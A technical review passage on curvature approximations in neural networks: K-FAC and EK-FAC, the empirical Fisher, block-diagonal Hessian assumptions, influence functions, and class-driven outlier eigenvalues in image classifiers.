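The standard approximation for this purpose is Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (K-FAC). *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced it to speed up training. K-FAC treats each weight matrix separately and approximates its curvature with two small matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and one from the gradients at its outputs. For a weight matrix with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, which has 16.8 million weights, the full block of the Fisher matrix would take up 1.1 petabytes as 32-bit numbers, while the two small matrices take up 134 megabytes.

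### From one layer's gradient to two small matrices

Suppose a layer receives an activation vector $a$ and computes $s = Wa$. Let $\delta$ be the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $s$. Changing the weight $W_{ij}$ changes only $s_i$, in proportion to $a_j$, so the derivative of the log-probability with respect to $W_{ij}$ is $\delta_i a_j$. The gradient for the whole matrix is therefore the outer product $\delta a^\top$.

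The Fisher matrix averages the products of pairs of such derivatives. For the weights $W_{ij}$ and $W_{kl}$, the entry is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta_i a_j\,\delta_k a_l] = \mathbb{E}[a_j a_l \cdot \delta_i\delta_k].$$

The Kronecker product $\otimes$ of two matrices contains every product of an entry of one with an entry of the other. The layer's Fisher block is thus an average of Kronecker products, and K-FAC replaces it with a Kronecker product of averages:

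$$F_W = \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top \otimes \delta\delta^\top\big] \;\approx\; \mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big] \otimes \mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big] = A \otimes S.$$

Computing the activation matrix $A$ requires only running the model forward. Computing the gradient matrix $S$ also requires backpropagation, using a label sampled from the model's own probabilities as if it were correct. A transformer applies the same weights at every token position, so the gradient for a sequence is a sum of outer products, one per position, and K-FAC needs a further assumption about how the positions combine.

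The replacement is exact when the products $a_ja_l$ are uncorrelated with the products $\delta_i\delta_k$. *Eigenvalue Corrected Noisy Natural Gradient* (2018) cites a proof that this holds for deep linear networks. With squared error, it holds because the sampled errors have the same distribution for every input and a linear network multiplies them by the same matrices on every backward pass, so $\delta$ is independent of $a$. Nonlinear units break this independence because both $a$ and $\delta$ depend on which units are active.

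Martens and Grosse thought the approximation was unlikely to become exact under realistic assumptions. They wrote its error as a sum of higher-order cumulants, statistics that vanish when all the variables are jointly normal. In a small digit classifier, the total error over the middle four layers was 2,894, against an upper bound of 4,135 computed from the cumulants. Departures from normality therefore account for the error in that network, but we can't tell from these two figures how large the error is relative to the matrix.

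### Eigenvectors as pieces of a weight matrix

K-FAC makes the eigenvectors easy to compute. If $u$ is an eigenvector of $A$ with eigenvalue $\alpha$, and $v$ is an eigenvector of $S$ with eigenvalue $\sigma$, then the rank-one weight direction $vu^\top$ is an eigenvector of $A\otimes S$ with eigenvalue $\alpha\sigma$. Adding $\varepsilon vu^\top$ to the weights changes the layer's output on input $a$ by $\varepsilon(u\cdot a)\,v$, so the change depends only on the input's component along $u$ and moves the output only along $v$.

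Take a layer with two inputs and two outputs, activation eigenvalues 4 and 1, and gradient eigenvalues 3 and 0.1. Its four weights give four components:

| | Gradient eigenvalue 3 | Gradient eigenvalue 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| **Activation eigenvalue 4** | 12 | 0.4 |
| **Activation eigenvalue 1** | 3 | 0.1 |

The component with eigenvalue 0.4 receives strong input but acts on an output direction that hardly affects the predictions. A component can also be flat because its input direction is rarely active. The eigenvalue alone does not distinguish the two cases.

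For the layer with 16.8 million weights, 8,192 short vectors specify all 16.8 million eigenvectors, including the flat ones that the Lanczos algorithm cannot separate. This works only because K-FAC assumes that every eigenvector, written as a matrix, has rank one, although a true eigenvector of the Fisher block can have any rank.

The true Fisher curvature along $vu^\top$ is the average of $(u\cdot a)^2(v\cdot\delta)^2$. It differs from K-FAC's value by a covariance:

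$$\mathbb{E}\big[(u\cdot a)^2(v\cdot\delta)^2\big] = \alpha\sigma + \mathrm{Cov}\big((u\cdot a)^2,\,(v\cdot\delta)^2\big).$$

*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) introduced EK-FAC, which keeps the eigenvectors of K-FAC but replaces the eigenvalues. It makes one more pass over the data to measure the average squared component of the per-example gradients along each eigenvector, and uses these averages as the new eigenvalues.

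### Two inputs that K-FAC mixes up

Suppose that a layer sees two inputs equally often. Input 1 produces activation $e_1$ and gradient $f_1$, and input 2 produces activation $e_2$ and gradient $f_2$. All four vectors have length one, and $e_1$ is at right angles to $e_2$, as $f_1$ is to $f_2$. Then

$$F_W = \tfrac12\, e_1e_1^\top\otimes f_1f_1^\top + \tfrac12\, e_2e_2^\top\otimes f_2f_2^\top.$$

K-FAC averages activations and gradients separately. Both $A$ and $S$ have eigenvalues ½ and ½, so every pairing gets ½ × ½ = ¼:

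| Component | True Fisher | K-FAC | EK-FAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| $e_1$ with $f_1$ | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| $e_2$ with $f_2$ | ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| $e_1$ with $f_2$ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |
| $e_2$ with $f_1$ | 0 | ¼ | 0 |

The loss is exactly flat along the two unused components, yet K-FAC gives them the same curvature as the two the layer uses. K-FAC averages activations and gradients separately, so it loses the information about which ones occur together.

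The error grows as mechanisms get rarer. With 1,000 inputs instead of two, each with its own activation and gradient directions, the true Fisher block has 1,000 components with curvature 1/1,000 and 999,000 with curvature zero, while K-FAC gives all one million the value 1/1,000,000. More generally, if a mechanism is active on a share $q$ of inputs, and its activation and gradient directions appear only then, its true curvature is proportional to $q$ and K-FAC's estimate to $q^2$. K-FAC therefore underestimates the curvature of a mechanism active on one input in a thousand by a factor of a thousand.

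A component that ranks as flat under K-FAC may be unused, or it may matter a great deal for the few inputs that use it. This ambiguity affects any attempt to locate specialized knowledge by curvature, including the work of Merullo and colleagues, who used K-FAC to choose which components to remove from a language model.

EK-FAC corrects K-FAC's curvature values only if it starts from the right eigenvectors. In the two-input example, $A$ has two equal eigenvalues, so any two perpendicular directions in the plane of $e_1$ and $e_2$ are valid eigenvectors. If the software returns the diagonals $(e_1\pm e_2)/\sqrt2$ instead of $e_1$ and $e_2$, both inputs have the same squared overlap with each diagonal, and EK-FAC gives ¼ four times, as K-FAC does. If input 1 has frequency 0.6 and input 2 has frequency 0.4, the eigenvectors are unique and EK-FAC recovers the true curvatures of 0.6, 0.4, 0 and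 0, while K-FAC gives 0.36, 0.16, 0.24 and 0.24.

Real models may well have many mechanisms that occur about equally often. In that case, small differences in frequency or overlap determine which mixtures of mechanisms become eigenvectors. Activation eigenvectors are also perpendicular to each other, so a layer with 4,096 inputs cannot have separate ones for more than 4,096 mechanisms.

George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC is never further from the true block than K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Large eigenvalues dominate this sum, so the result is weak evidence about how well EK-FAC approximates the small ones. George and colleagues also note that the result does not guarantee a better approximation of the inverse, where small eigenvalues matter most.

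EK-FAC can narrow the spectrum of a block but never widen it. Its eigenvalues are the diagonal entries of the true block in a rotated basis, and by a classical theorem of Schur, these entries are never more spread out than the block's true eigenvalues. EK-FAC's largest eigenvalue is therefore at most the true largest, and its smallest is at least the true smallest. If its eigenvectors are poor, steep directions look less steep and flat ones less flat.

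### Curvature between layers

Both methods usually set the curvature between different weight matrices to zero, which makes the approximate matrix block-diagonal. For example, *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution* (2026) does this to invert one block at a time.

In the two-weight network, dropping the entries between layers removes the flat direction. At $(1,1)$, all four entries of the full matrix equal 1, which gives one steep direction and one exactly flat one. The two weights belong to different layers, so the block-diagonal matrix keeps only the diagonal entries and has a curvature of 1 in every direction. To second order, raising both weights by 0.1 increases the loss by 0.02, and raising one by 0.1 while lowering the other by the same amount leaves it unchanged. The block-diagonal matrix predicts an increase of 0.01 in both cases.

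Granziol and Juarev tested the assumption that the Hessian is block-diagonal on two language models. They divided the weights into blocks, one for each transformer layer, and multiplied the Hessian by a random probe. Then, for each block, they set the probe to zero outside that block, multiplied again, and compared the two results within the block. If the Hessian were block-diagonal, the results would have a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

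| | Qwen, 0.6 billion weights | DeepSeek coding model, 1.3 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Text | WikiText | coding problems, loss on the solutions only |
| Blocks | 28 | 24 |
| Relative error, mean and spread over blocks | 0.941 ± 0.059 | 1.214 ± 0.150 |
| Cosine, mean and spread over blocks | 0.311 ± 0.120 | 0.004 ± 0.127 |

Granziol and Juarev conclude that block-diagonal approximations can fail catastrophically. Their results for the two models need to be considered separately, because only the Qwen figures are consistent with what exact Hessian-vector products should give.

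Let $D$ be the part of a block's result that comes from its own weights and $O$ the part that comes from all the other layers. The full probe gives $D+O$ and the masked probe gives $D$. Reversing the sign of the probe inside the block reverses $D$ but leaves $O$ alone. Since both versions of the probe are equally likely, $D\cdot O$ is zero on average. If many eigenvectors contribute to the result, $D$ and $O$ should be nearly at right angles in every block, and Pythagoras's theorem gives

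$$\text{error}^2 + \text{cosine}^2 = \frac{|O|^2}{|D+O|^2} + \frac{|D|^2}{|D+O|^2} = 1.$$

For Qwen, the mean squared error is $0.941^2 + 0.059^2 = 0.889$ and the mean squared cosine is $0.311^2+0.120^2 = 0.111$. They add up to 1.000, as they must for exact products.

The other layers thus contribute about eight times as much to the squared length of the result as the block itself. If the probe covered only these 28 blocks, each of the other 27 contributes about 0.3 times as much on average. The squared length is proportional, on average, to the sum of a block's squared entries, so a diagonal block has a little over three times the squared norm of a typical off-diagonal one. Qwen's Hessian is concentrated on the diagonal, but the off-diagonal blocks are still far too large to neglect.

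The coding model's figures do not fit this pattern, since its mean squares are 1.50 and 0.02. For any two vectors, with $r$ the length of the masked result divided by that of the full one,

$$\text{error}^2 = 1 + r^2 - 2r\cdot\text{cosine}.$$

If the cosine is near zero, $r^2$ must be about ½, so the masked result would be about 0.7 times as long as the full one and at right angles to it. With exact products, this is possible only if $D\cdot O = -|D|^2$, meaning that in almost every block the contributions from other layers happened to cancel the block's own response along $D$. A random probe is just as likely to give $D\cdot O$ the opposite sign.

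Numerical noise explains the figures more easily. Two results consisting only of independent noise of equal size would have a cosine of 0 and a relative error of $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$. If the full result also contained a real response from other layers, with the same squared length as the noise, the error would be $\sqrt{1.5} \approx 1.22$, close to the reported 1.214. The finite differences could be noisy because the setup allowed mixed-precision arithmetic. The model also stayed in training mode, so any dropout (the random switching-off of units) would change from one pass to the next. Computing the same product twice and comparing the results would settle the question. Granziol and Juarev attribute the final block's much higher cosine to its having fewer later layers to couple with, but the block could also just have had enough curvature to stand out from noise.

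Neither result shows whether the top eigenvectors stay within layers. Multiplying the Hessian by a random probe combines all the eigenvectors, each weighted in proportion to its eigenvalue, and the small spread of the cosines suggests that many contributed. A direct test would be to multiply the full Hessian by a leading eigenvector from one block and check whether the product points the same way. If the top eigenvectors do cross layers, the blocks could greatly understate their eigenvalues. For example, if a single steep direction were spread evenly over 28 layers, no block would have an eigenvalue above 1/28 of the true one.

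The test also used the Hessian, whereas K-FAC approximates the Gauss-Newton matrix. In ReLU networks, the difference between the two, called the residual, consists entirely of cross-layer terms. Transformers are a different kind of network, but some of the curvature that Granziol and Juarev found between layers may also belong to the residual, which K-FAC omits.

Ignoring the curvature between layers causes much less error when components change one at a time. The curvature along a single component $vu^\top$ depends only on its own layer's block, so EK-FAC gives the component's exact Fisher curvature in the whole model, provided the averages use complete gradients and sampled labels. The terms between layers matter when an edit changes many components together, as most edits do.

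The terms between layers that a block-diagonal approximation drops may also matter less for the inverse of the Fisher matrix. In their small digit classifier, Martens and Grosse found that the inverse was roughly block-diagonal even though the matrix itself was not. Each row of an inverse covariance matrix gives, up to scale, the best linear prediction of one variable from all the others. The most useful predictors of a weight's gradient tend to be the gradients of other weights in the same layer, even if gradients in distant layers correlate with it. A block-diagonal approximation can therefore be adequate for a method that uses inverse curvature but poor for finding steep directions.

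### What goes wrong with the empirical Fisher

Software can also compute K-FAC from the labels in the data, and the result then approximates the empirical Fisher. The code in the tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) has a setting for the type of Fisher matrix. George and colleagues used the empirical version in all their experiments. The name K-FAC therefore does not specify which matrix a study approximated.

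Kunstner and colleagues showed that the difference between the empirical Fisher and the Fisher matrix can be extreme. With squared error, the empirical Fisher weights each example by its squared error, so it shrinks to zero as the network fits the data, while the Fisher matrix approaches the Hessian. The two-weight network fits its only example exactly at $(1,1)$. Its Fisher matrix and Hessian both have the eigenvalue 2 there, but every entry of its empirical Fisher is zero.

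Suppose, for example, that a language model is choosing between two tokens and gives probability $p$ to the one that actually comes next. With respect to the difference between the two tokens' scores, the Fisher value is $p(1-p)$ and the empirical Fisher value is $(1-p)^2$.

| Probability of the actual token | Fisher | Empirical Fisher |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
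| 0.01 | 0.0099 | 0.98 |

If a model assigns one token a 99% probability and another 1%, the empirical Fisher gives the example 99 times too little weight when the likely token occurs and 99 times too much when the unlikely one does. Models predict memorized passages with high confidence, so the empirical Fisher makes these passages look flat whatever the curvature of the loss. A study that links memorization to curvature therefore needs labels sampled from the model's predictions.

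The empirical Fisher and the Fisher matrix agree when the model's probabilities match the true ones, but Kunstner and colleagues point out that good accuracy does not ensure this. In their logistic regression examples, the two matrices differed widely for models that were at least 85% accurate and agreed for one that was 73% accurate. When used to rescale gradients, the empirical Fisher sometimes produced updates that pointed almost opposite to those from the Fisher matrix. Kunstner and colleagues suggest that the empirical Fisher helps in training because it measures how noisy the gradients are, not curvature.

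The empirical Fisher saves no computation over an unbiased estimate of the Fisher matrix, which needs only one label per example, sampled from the model's predictions. Kunstner and colleagues attribute the habit of using the empirical Fisher to a lack of convenient software for the alternative.

### Evidence from influence functions

Influence functions provide most of the evidence on how much these approximations matter in practice. They estimate how removing one training example would change the model's loss on some query, without retraining. If $g_{\text{train}}$ and $g_{\text{query}}$ are the two gradients with respect to the weights, the score is

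$$I = g_{\text{query}}^\top\,(C + \lambda I_p)^{-1}\,g_{\text{train}},$$

where $C$ is a curvature matrix, $I_p$ is the identity matrix and $\lambda$ is a small positive number called damping, which keeps the inverse finite. The inverse divides each part of the gradient by the curvature in its direction. Examples that push the weights along flat directions therefore count for more, because little in the rest of the data pushes back.

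In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) were the first to use EK-FAC to compute influence functions, and the first to apply influence functions to language models with at least 810 million parameters. They could not retrain such models for every example, so they checked their scores against the solution of a modified problem, in which one training example is given more weight while the model is kept close to its current state.

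*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues, 2025) tested influence scores against real retraining, which was feasible because the networks were tiny and classified 8-by-8 images of digits. The scores were computed with the Hessian, the Gauss-Newton matrix, the Gauss-Newton matrix with separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC. The researchers trained about 5,000 networks per setting on random halves of the data and measured how well the scores predicted the outcomes. Accuracy was generally highest with the Hessian and fell in the order listed.

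They also measured how much each step adds to the error of the inverse and how much it takes from the accuracy of the scores. These are the figures for networks of depth 8 and width 16, as shares of the total change from the Hessian to K-FAC:

| Step | Error, 10 epochs | Lost accuracy, 10 epochs | Error, 1,000 epochs | Lost accuracy, 1,000 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hessian to Gauss-Newton | 4% | 72% | under 1% | 5% |
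| Gauss-Newton to separate layers | 7% | 13% | 8% | 47% |
| Separate layers to EK-FAC | 30% | −2% | 51% | 9% |
| EK-FAC to K-FAC | 60% | 18% | 41% | 39% |

Hong and colleagues conclude that K-FAC's wrong eigenvalues account for most of the error and most of the lost accuracy. The table supports this for the error at 10 epochs, but not for the accuracy. Early in training, most of the accuracy loss came from dropping the residual part. In fully trained networks, ignoring the curvature between layers reduced accuracy the most, although it added only 8% of the error. An approximation can therefore be close to the true matrix on average and still lose the part that a particular application needs.

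The eigenvectors of K-FAC and EK-FAC also overlapped less with those of the true blocks in deeper networks. This undermines an error bound in *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025), which depends only on how well EK-FAC estimates the eigenvalues. The derivation assumes that the true matrix and the approximation have the same eigenvectors, so the bound omits the error from mismatched eigenvectors, which correcting the eigenvalues cannot remove.

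In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also found that a more accurate inverse significantly improved attribution. They used EK-FAC as the starting point for an iterative solver, which came closer to the true inverse Hessian-vector product than EK-FAC alone.

### Random projection and tests on language models

For a language model, comparing millions of training examples with many queries means storing one gradient per example, each as large as the model. Random projection compresses each gradient, which has $p$ entries, by multiplying it by a random matrix $\Phi$ with only $k$ rows, whose entries are typically $\pm 1/\sqrt k$. The columns of $\Phi$, one per weight, are nearly orthogonal, so the inner product of two compressed gradients is close to that of the originals. The typical error is about $1/\sqrt k$ times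 the product of the original gradients' norms, or one percent of that product for $k = 10{,}000$.

The curvature matrix of the compressed gradients has only $k$ rows and is easy to invert, but it cannot be used to locate anything in the weights. The rows of $\Phi$ span $k$ random directions out of $p$, so they capture only about $k/p$ of any eigenvector's squared length. With 100 million weights and $k=10{,}000$, that is one part in ten thousand. Flat directions are affected most, because their contributions are too small to distinguish from the one-percent error.

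In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of scoring compressed gradients. The first used no curvature. The second, TrackStar, estimated an empirical Fisher from the compressed gradients. The third applied K-FAC, with sampled labels, during compression. To find out which training sentences mattered, they trained GPT-2-type models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or mentioned a particular fact. They kept the queries that only the model trained on all the sentences got right, and checked how many of the ten highest-scoring sentences came from the removed set.

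K-FAC did best on all four grammatical patterns and TrackStar on facts, while the method without curvature was consistently the weakest. The share of correct sentences ranged from up to 86% for sentences with "there are" and a quantifier to 30% for reflexive pronouns such as "himself". For the pronouns, a simple word-matching search reached 100%. Curvature improved the rankings, but we cannot learn why by comparing K-FAC with TrackStar, because they differ in both their labels and the structure they assume.

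EK-FAC hardly improved on K-FAC in these models. Their rankings had a correlation of at least 0.97, and the average share of correct sentences was 56.1% for EK-FAC and 55.9% for K-FAC. Replacing the random projection with a low-rank approximation of the query gradients changed the rankings far more, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.75. The small difference between EK-FAC and K-FAC seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who found that the step from EK-FAC to K-FAC accounted for 39% of the lost accuracy in their fully trained networks.

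Damping probably explains part of the difference. Hong and colleagues used none and instead discarded eigenvalues below $10^{-4}$. Grosse and colleagues set the damping to a tenth of each layer's average eigenvalue, and Sindlinger and colleagues used a similar scale. If the average is 1, the damping is 0.1, so eigenvalues of 0.01 and 0.001 give divisors of 0.11 and 0.101, which differ by 9% although the eigenvalues differ by a factor of ten. When a few outliers dominate the average, most eigenvalues lie far below it, so damping hides most errors in the tail. *Steering by Influence* (2026) notes that very heavy damping reduces the score to plain gradient similarity.

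The two-input example suggests another reason. K-FAC's worst mistake there is to assign curvature to the unused pairings, $e_1$ with $f_2$ and $e_2$ with $f_1$. No training gradient has any component along these pairings, so the mistake doesn't affect influence scores. For a query like input 1, both K-FAC and EK-FAC rank input 1 first and give input 2 a score of zero, even though half of K-FAC's eigenvalues are ¼ instead of 0. Success at influence scoring is therefore weak evidence that K-FAC can separate used from unused directions, which is what locating knowledge requires.

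### Which approximation suits which question

A researcher who already has a candidate direction can compute its curvature in the full model without approximating the Hessian. This takes one Hessian-vector product, and the result is exact up to numerical error and includes all the terms between layers. The same method works for a whole edit. If $d$ is the edit's total change to the weights, $\tfrac12 d^\top Hd$ is the second-order term in the predicted change in loss. K-FAC is therefore a reasonable way to propose directions even where its eigenvalues are unreliable, as long as researchers then measure the curvature of the few directions that matter.

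For the largest eigenvalues of a whole model, Lanczos on the full matrix is the better choice, because per-layer methods can miss steep directions that span many layers. A less accurate approximation is enough for ranking training examples by influence. On small language models, K-FAC with sampled labels and ordinary damping did about as well as EK-FAC. Random projection is also acceptable for ranking, because the result is a list of examples rather than a set of weights.

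EK-FAC is needed to order all the components of a weight matrix from steep to flat. It measures millions of curvatures in one extra pass, and it improves on K-FAC most for mechanisms that few inputs use. The labels should come from the model, and the text should contain enough cases of the behavior being studied. Even then, the components are only candidate mechanisms, because their directions come from separate averages of activations and gradients, and the method does not guarantee that these directions match the model's mechanisms.

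## Outlier eigenvalues in image classifiers: theory and measurement

The largest curvature eigenvalues of a network are the easiest to estimate, and in image classifiers researchers can also explain where they come from. A ten-class classifier often has about ten eigenvalues far above the rest, and their eigenvectors reflect the classes. This is the first strong case in which curvature corresponds to something a network has learned.

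### Counting the outliers

In *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* (2016), Sagun and colleagues compared digits with random patterns and found that nearly all of the Hessian's eigenvalues lay in a bulk close to zero. A handful of outliers lay clearly above the bulk, and their number seemed to depend on the data.

To test this, Sagun, Evci and colleagues (2017), in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks*, made datasets with 2, 5, 10, 20 or 50 classes, each a random cluster of points, and trained small networks to classify the points. The networks had 4,022 to 5,510 weights, few enough to compute every eigenvalue. Sagun and colleagues expected about one outlier per cluster, because points from the same cluster should contribute similar terms to the Gauss-Newton matrix. If the contributions within a cluster were identical, adding points to it would not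 add non-zero eigenvalues.

In the spectrum they plotted, the number of outliers matched the number of clusters exactly. Their full results are less tidy, because the count depends on where one draws the line between outliers and bulk. They tried three rules: cut at the largest gap between neighboring eigenvalues, cut at the largest ratio, or look for the bend in the plotted curve and set a threshold there. For the eigenvalues 10, 4, 3.5, 3 and 0.1, the largest gap comes after the first and the largest ratio after the fourth, so the first rule finds one outlier and the second finds four. These are the counts for ReLU networks trained on the full dataset at every step or on small random batches:

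| Clusters | Full data: gap | Full data: ratio | Full data: bend | Batches: gap | Batches: ratio | Batches: bend |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 11 | 12 | 10 | 2 | 14 | 15 |
| 20 | 4 | 21 | 21 | 2 | 3 | 21 |
| 50 | 50 | 51 | 49 | 50 | 51 | 49 |

Sagun and colleagues tested 19 settings, including networks with a different activation function and more widely spread inputs. The gap rule's count was within one of the number of clusters in 12 settings, the ratio rule's in 8, and the bend rule's in 13 of the 15 where they applied it. However, the bend rule also leaves the most room for the expected answer to influence the count. These results support the claim that there are about as many outliers as classes, but not that the numbers match exactly.

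Network size mattered much less. On 1,000 handwritten digits, networks with 10, 30, 50 and 70 hidden units had nearly the same large eigenvalues, although the largest network had several times as many weights as the smallest. Training with batches of 512 examples instead of 10 left the number of outliers unchanged but made them larger. The number of outliers therefore seems to depend mainly on the data, while their size also depends on the training method.

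### Grouping gradients by class

*Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum* (Papyan, 2019) explained the number of outliers by sorting the gradients that make up the Gauss-Newton matrix $G$ into groups. The explanation here follows *Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020), which defines the groups slightly differently.

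For softmax with cross-entropy, $G$ equals the Fisher matrix, which averages over every label the model considers possible. With $C$ classes,

$$G = \frac1n\sum_i\sum_{c'=1}^{C} p(c'\,|\,x_i)\; g_i(c')\,g_i(c')^\top,$$

where $g_i(c')$ is the gradient of the log-probability of label $c'$ on example $i$. Every gradient belongs to a true class $c$ and a label $c'$. A photograph of a cat, for example, contributes one gradient for the label "cat", one for "dog", one for "truck" and so on, each weighted by the probability the network gives that label.

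Let $m_{cc'}$ be the weighted average of these gradients over all examples of class $c$, and $w_{cc'}$ their total weight. Let $m_c$ be the weighted average of $m_{cc'}$ over the wrong labels, $c' \neq c$, and $w_c$ the total weight of those labels. An average of squares equals the square of the average plus the variance. Applying this rule first to the examples in each group and then to the wrong labels of each class gives

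$$G = \underbrace{\sum_c w_c\, m_c m_c^\top}_{\text{class means}} + \underbrace{\sum_c\sum_{c'\neq c} w_{cc'}\,(m_{cc'}-m_c)(m_{cc'}-m_c)^\top}_{\text{cross-class means}} + \underbrace{W}_{\text{within-class scatter}} + \underbrace{\sum_c w_{cc}\,m_{cc}m_{cc}^\top}_{\text{correct labels}}.$$

The last term is close to zero after training because the average gradient for the correct label is nearly zero. The class means contribute $C$ rank-one terms, so they produce at most $C$ non-zero eigenvalues. The cross-class means contribute $C(C-1)$ terms, but their deviations average to zero within each class, which leaves at most $C(C-2)$ non-zero eigenvalues. For ten classes, these limits are 10 and 80. The scatter $W$ contains the differences between individual examples and can have far more non-zero eigenvalues.

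The last layer of a small classifier shows why the class means produce the *largest* eigenvalues, which these limits do not explain. The layer has one row of weights per class, and each class's score is the inner product of its row with an activation vector $h$. Suppose there are three classes, and the network is almost certain of the right one and splits the remaining probability equally between the other two. For an input of class 1, the gradient for label 2 is approximately $(-1, 1, 0)$ times $h$, which subtracts $h$ from the first row and adds it to the second. The gradient for label 3 is $(-1, 0, 1)$ times $h$. Both lower the score of class 1, so averaging them keeps that component, and the class mean is $(-1, \tfrac12, \tfrac12)$ times $h$. The deviations from the mean are only $\pm(0, \tfrac12, -\tfrac12)$ times $h$.

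If the three classes' activation vectors are equal in length and at right angles to one another, the class means produce three equal eigenvalues, each three times as large as those from the deviations. With $C$ classes, the ratio is $C$. A ten-class layer of this kind would have 10 large eigenvalues and 80 that are a tenth as large.

Real classes share part of their activations, which makes one of the outlier eigenvalues smaller. If all three classes had the same $h$, the class means would be $(-1,\tfrac12,\tfrac12)$, $(\tfrac12,-1,\tfrac12)$ and $(\tfrac12,\tfrac12,-1)$ times $h$. These sum to zero, so they span only two directions. The missing direction raises all three scores equally, which leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged. If the activation vectors have length one and an inner product of ½ with each other, the three eigenvalues from the class means are in the ratio 5 : 5 : 2.

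The one eigenvalue that differs from the rest can also be the largest. If every class mean has squared length $s$ and every pair has inner product $r$, the eigenvalues are proportional to $s-r$, which occurs $C-1$ times, and $s+(C-1)r$, which occurs once. When $r$ is negative, as in the last layer, the single eigenvalue is smaller than the others. When $r$ is positive, the class means share a common component and the single eigenvalue is the largest. Papyan's 2020 schematic, which is meant to cover activations and other quantities as well as gradients, shows this second case, with one isolated outlier above $C-1$ others. Papers that count $C$ outliers and papers that count $C-1$ can therefore both be right.

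### Spectra of larger networks

Researchers can predict the outliers without estimating any large eigenvalues, because the non-zero eigenvalues of the class-mean term equal those of a $C \times C$ table of inner products between the class means. A computer can find the table's eigenvalues instantly. Papyan trained three standard architectures on three ten-class image datasets, using 20 training set sizes, and compared the predicted outliers with the leading eigenvalues of $G$. The true values were somewhat larger than predicted. They can never be smaller, because the other terms in the sum have no negative eigenvalues.

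The 2020 paper tested the attribution by removing one term at a time from the matrix and re-estimating the spectrum. For VGG11, a network with 28 million weights trained on 136 photographs per class, removing the class means eliminated the ten outliers. Removing the within-class scatter eliminated the main bulk, and removing the cross-class means eliminated a small separate cluster below the main bulk. Cross-class means therefore do not always produce outliers.

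These removals change only the matrix, not the network. They show which gradients produce which eigenvalues, but not how changing the weights along the corresponding eigenvectors would affect the network's predictions.

Papyan also split the full Hessian of VGG11 trained on digits into the Gauss-Newton matrix and a residual. Removing the Gauss-Newton matrix eliminated the outliers, while removing the residual left them in place but shrank the bulk considerably. Methods that approximate only the Gauss-Newton matrix, such as K-FAC, can therefore capture the class outliers but miss much of the Hessian's bulk.

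Ghorbani, Krishnan and Xiao (2019), in *An Investigation into Neural Net Optimization via Hessian Eigenvalue Density*, estimated spectra for several image classifiers, most with more than ten million weights, using 90 Lanczos steps and the entire training set. More than 99.99% of the eigenvalues were close to zero. The gap between the outliers and the bulk depended heavily on batch normalization, a common technique that shifts and rescales a layer's values using their mean and spread over the current batch of examples. In networks without it, the outliers were far above the bulk, and adding it moved them much closer. The outliers grew when it was removed from networks that had it.

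They then trained a network that normalized with the mean and spread of the whole dataset instead of the current batch. Strong outliers returned and training became much slower. The largest eigenvalue was about the same size as before, but it was now larger relative to the others.

Papyan's networks used batch normalization and still had about ten outliers. This finding may differ less than it seems to from that of Ghorbani and colleagues, who measured the largest eigenvalue divided by the $K$-th largest, where $K$ is the number of classes. If a network has $K$ outliers of similar size, this ratio is close to one no matter how far they are above the bulk. Papyan plotted the density of eigenvalues on a logarithmic scale, where even moderately separated outliers are visible. Batch normalization probably makes the outliers less extreme without always removing them.

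Results from small datasets also do not always carry over to large ones. In the small networks of Sagun and colleagues, the negative eigenvalues after training were tiny compared with the outliers. Ghorbani and colleagues studied a network trained on ImageNet, a dataset of more than a million photographs, and found that the negative eigenvalues had a total magnitude of 0.434 and the positive ones 0.449. All of this negative curvature comes from the residual part, which remained because the network could not fit ImageNet perfectly.

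### Outliers within a single layer

Papyan's class-based account explains the number of outliers but not how their eigenvectors are arranged in the weights. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) studied this arrangement one layer at a time in *Dissecting Hessian*. Their approximation resembles K-FAC and uses the same matrix for the layer's inputs, but it replaces the gradient matrix with the Hessian of the loss with respect to the layer's outputs. They compared its eigenvectors with estimates of the true ones in several small and medium-sized classifiers.

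The approximation worked reasonably well for the leading eigenvectors. When Wu and colleagues reshaped each of these eigenvectors to the dimensions of the weight matrix, the result was close to rank one, as K-FAC assumes. The comparison supports that assumption for high-curvature directions but does not test it for low-curvature ones.

The leading eigenvectors also shared nearly the same input direction. Most layers receive the output of a ReLU, which is never negative, so the average input is large compared with the variation around it. Suppose a layer receives 100 independent inputs, each the ReLU of a standard normal variable. Each input has a mean of 0.40 and a variance of 0.34. The input matrix then has one eigenvalue of 16.3, along the direction of the mean, and 99 eigenvalues of 0.34. The layer's leading eigenvectors combine this one input direction with different output directions,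 so its largest eigenvalues are approximately the output matrix's eigenvalues multiplied by a constant.

This also helps explain the effect of batch normalization. Subtracting the mean from the 100 inputs would reduce the eigenvalue of 16.3 to 0.34, the same as the others. In networks with batch normalization, Wu and colleagues found that the input matrix was much further from rank one and that the layer often lost its few dominant eigenvalues. The order of operations may matter, because a ReLU placed after the normalization makes the average input positive again.

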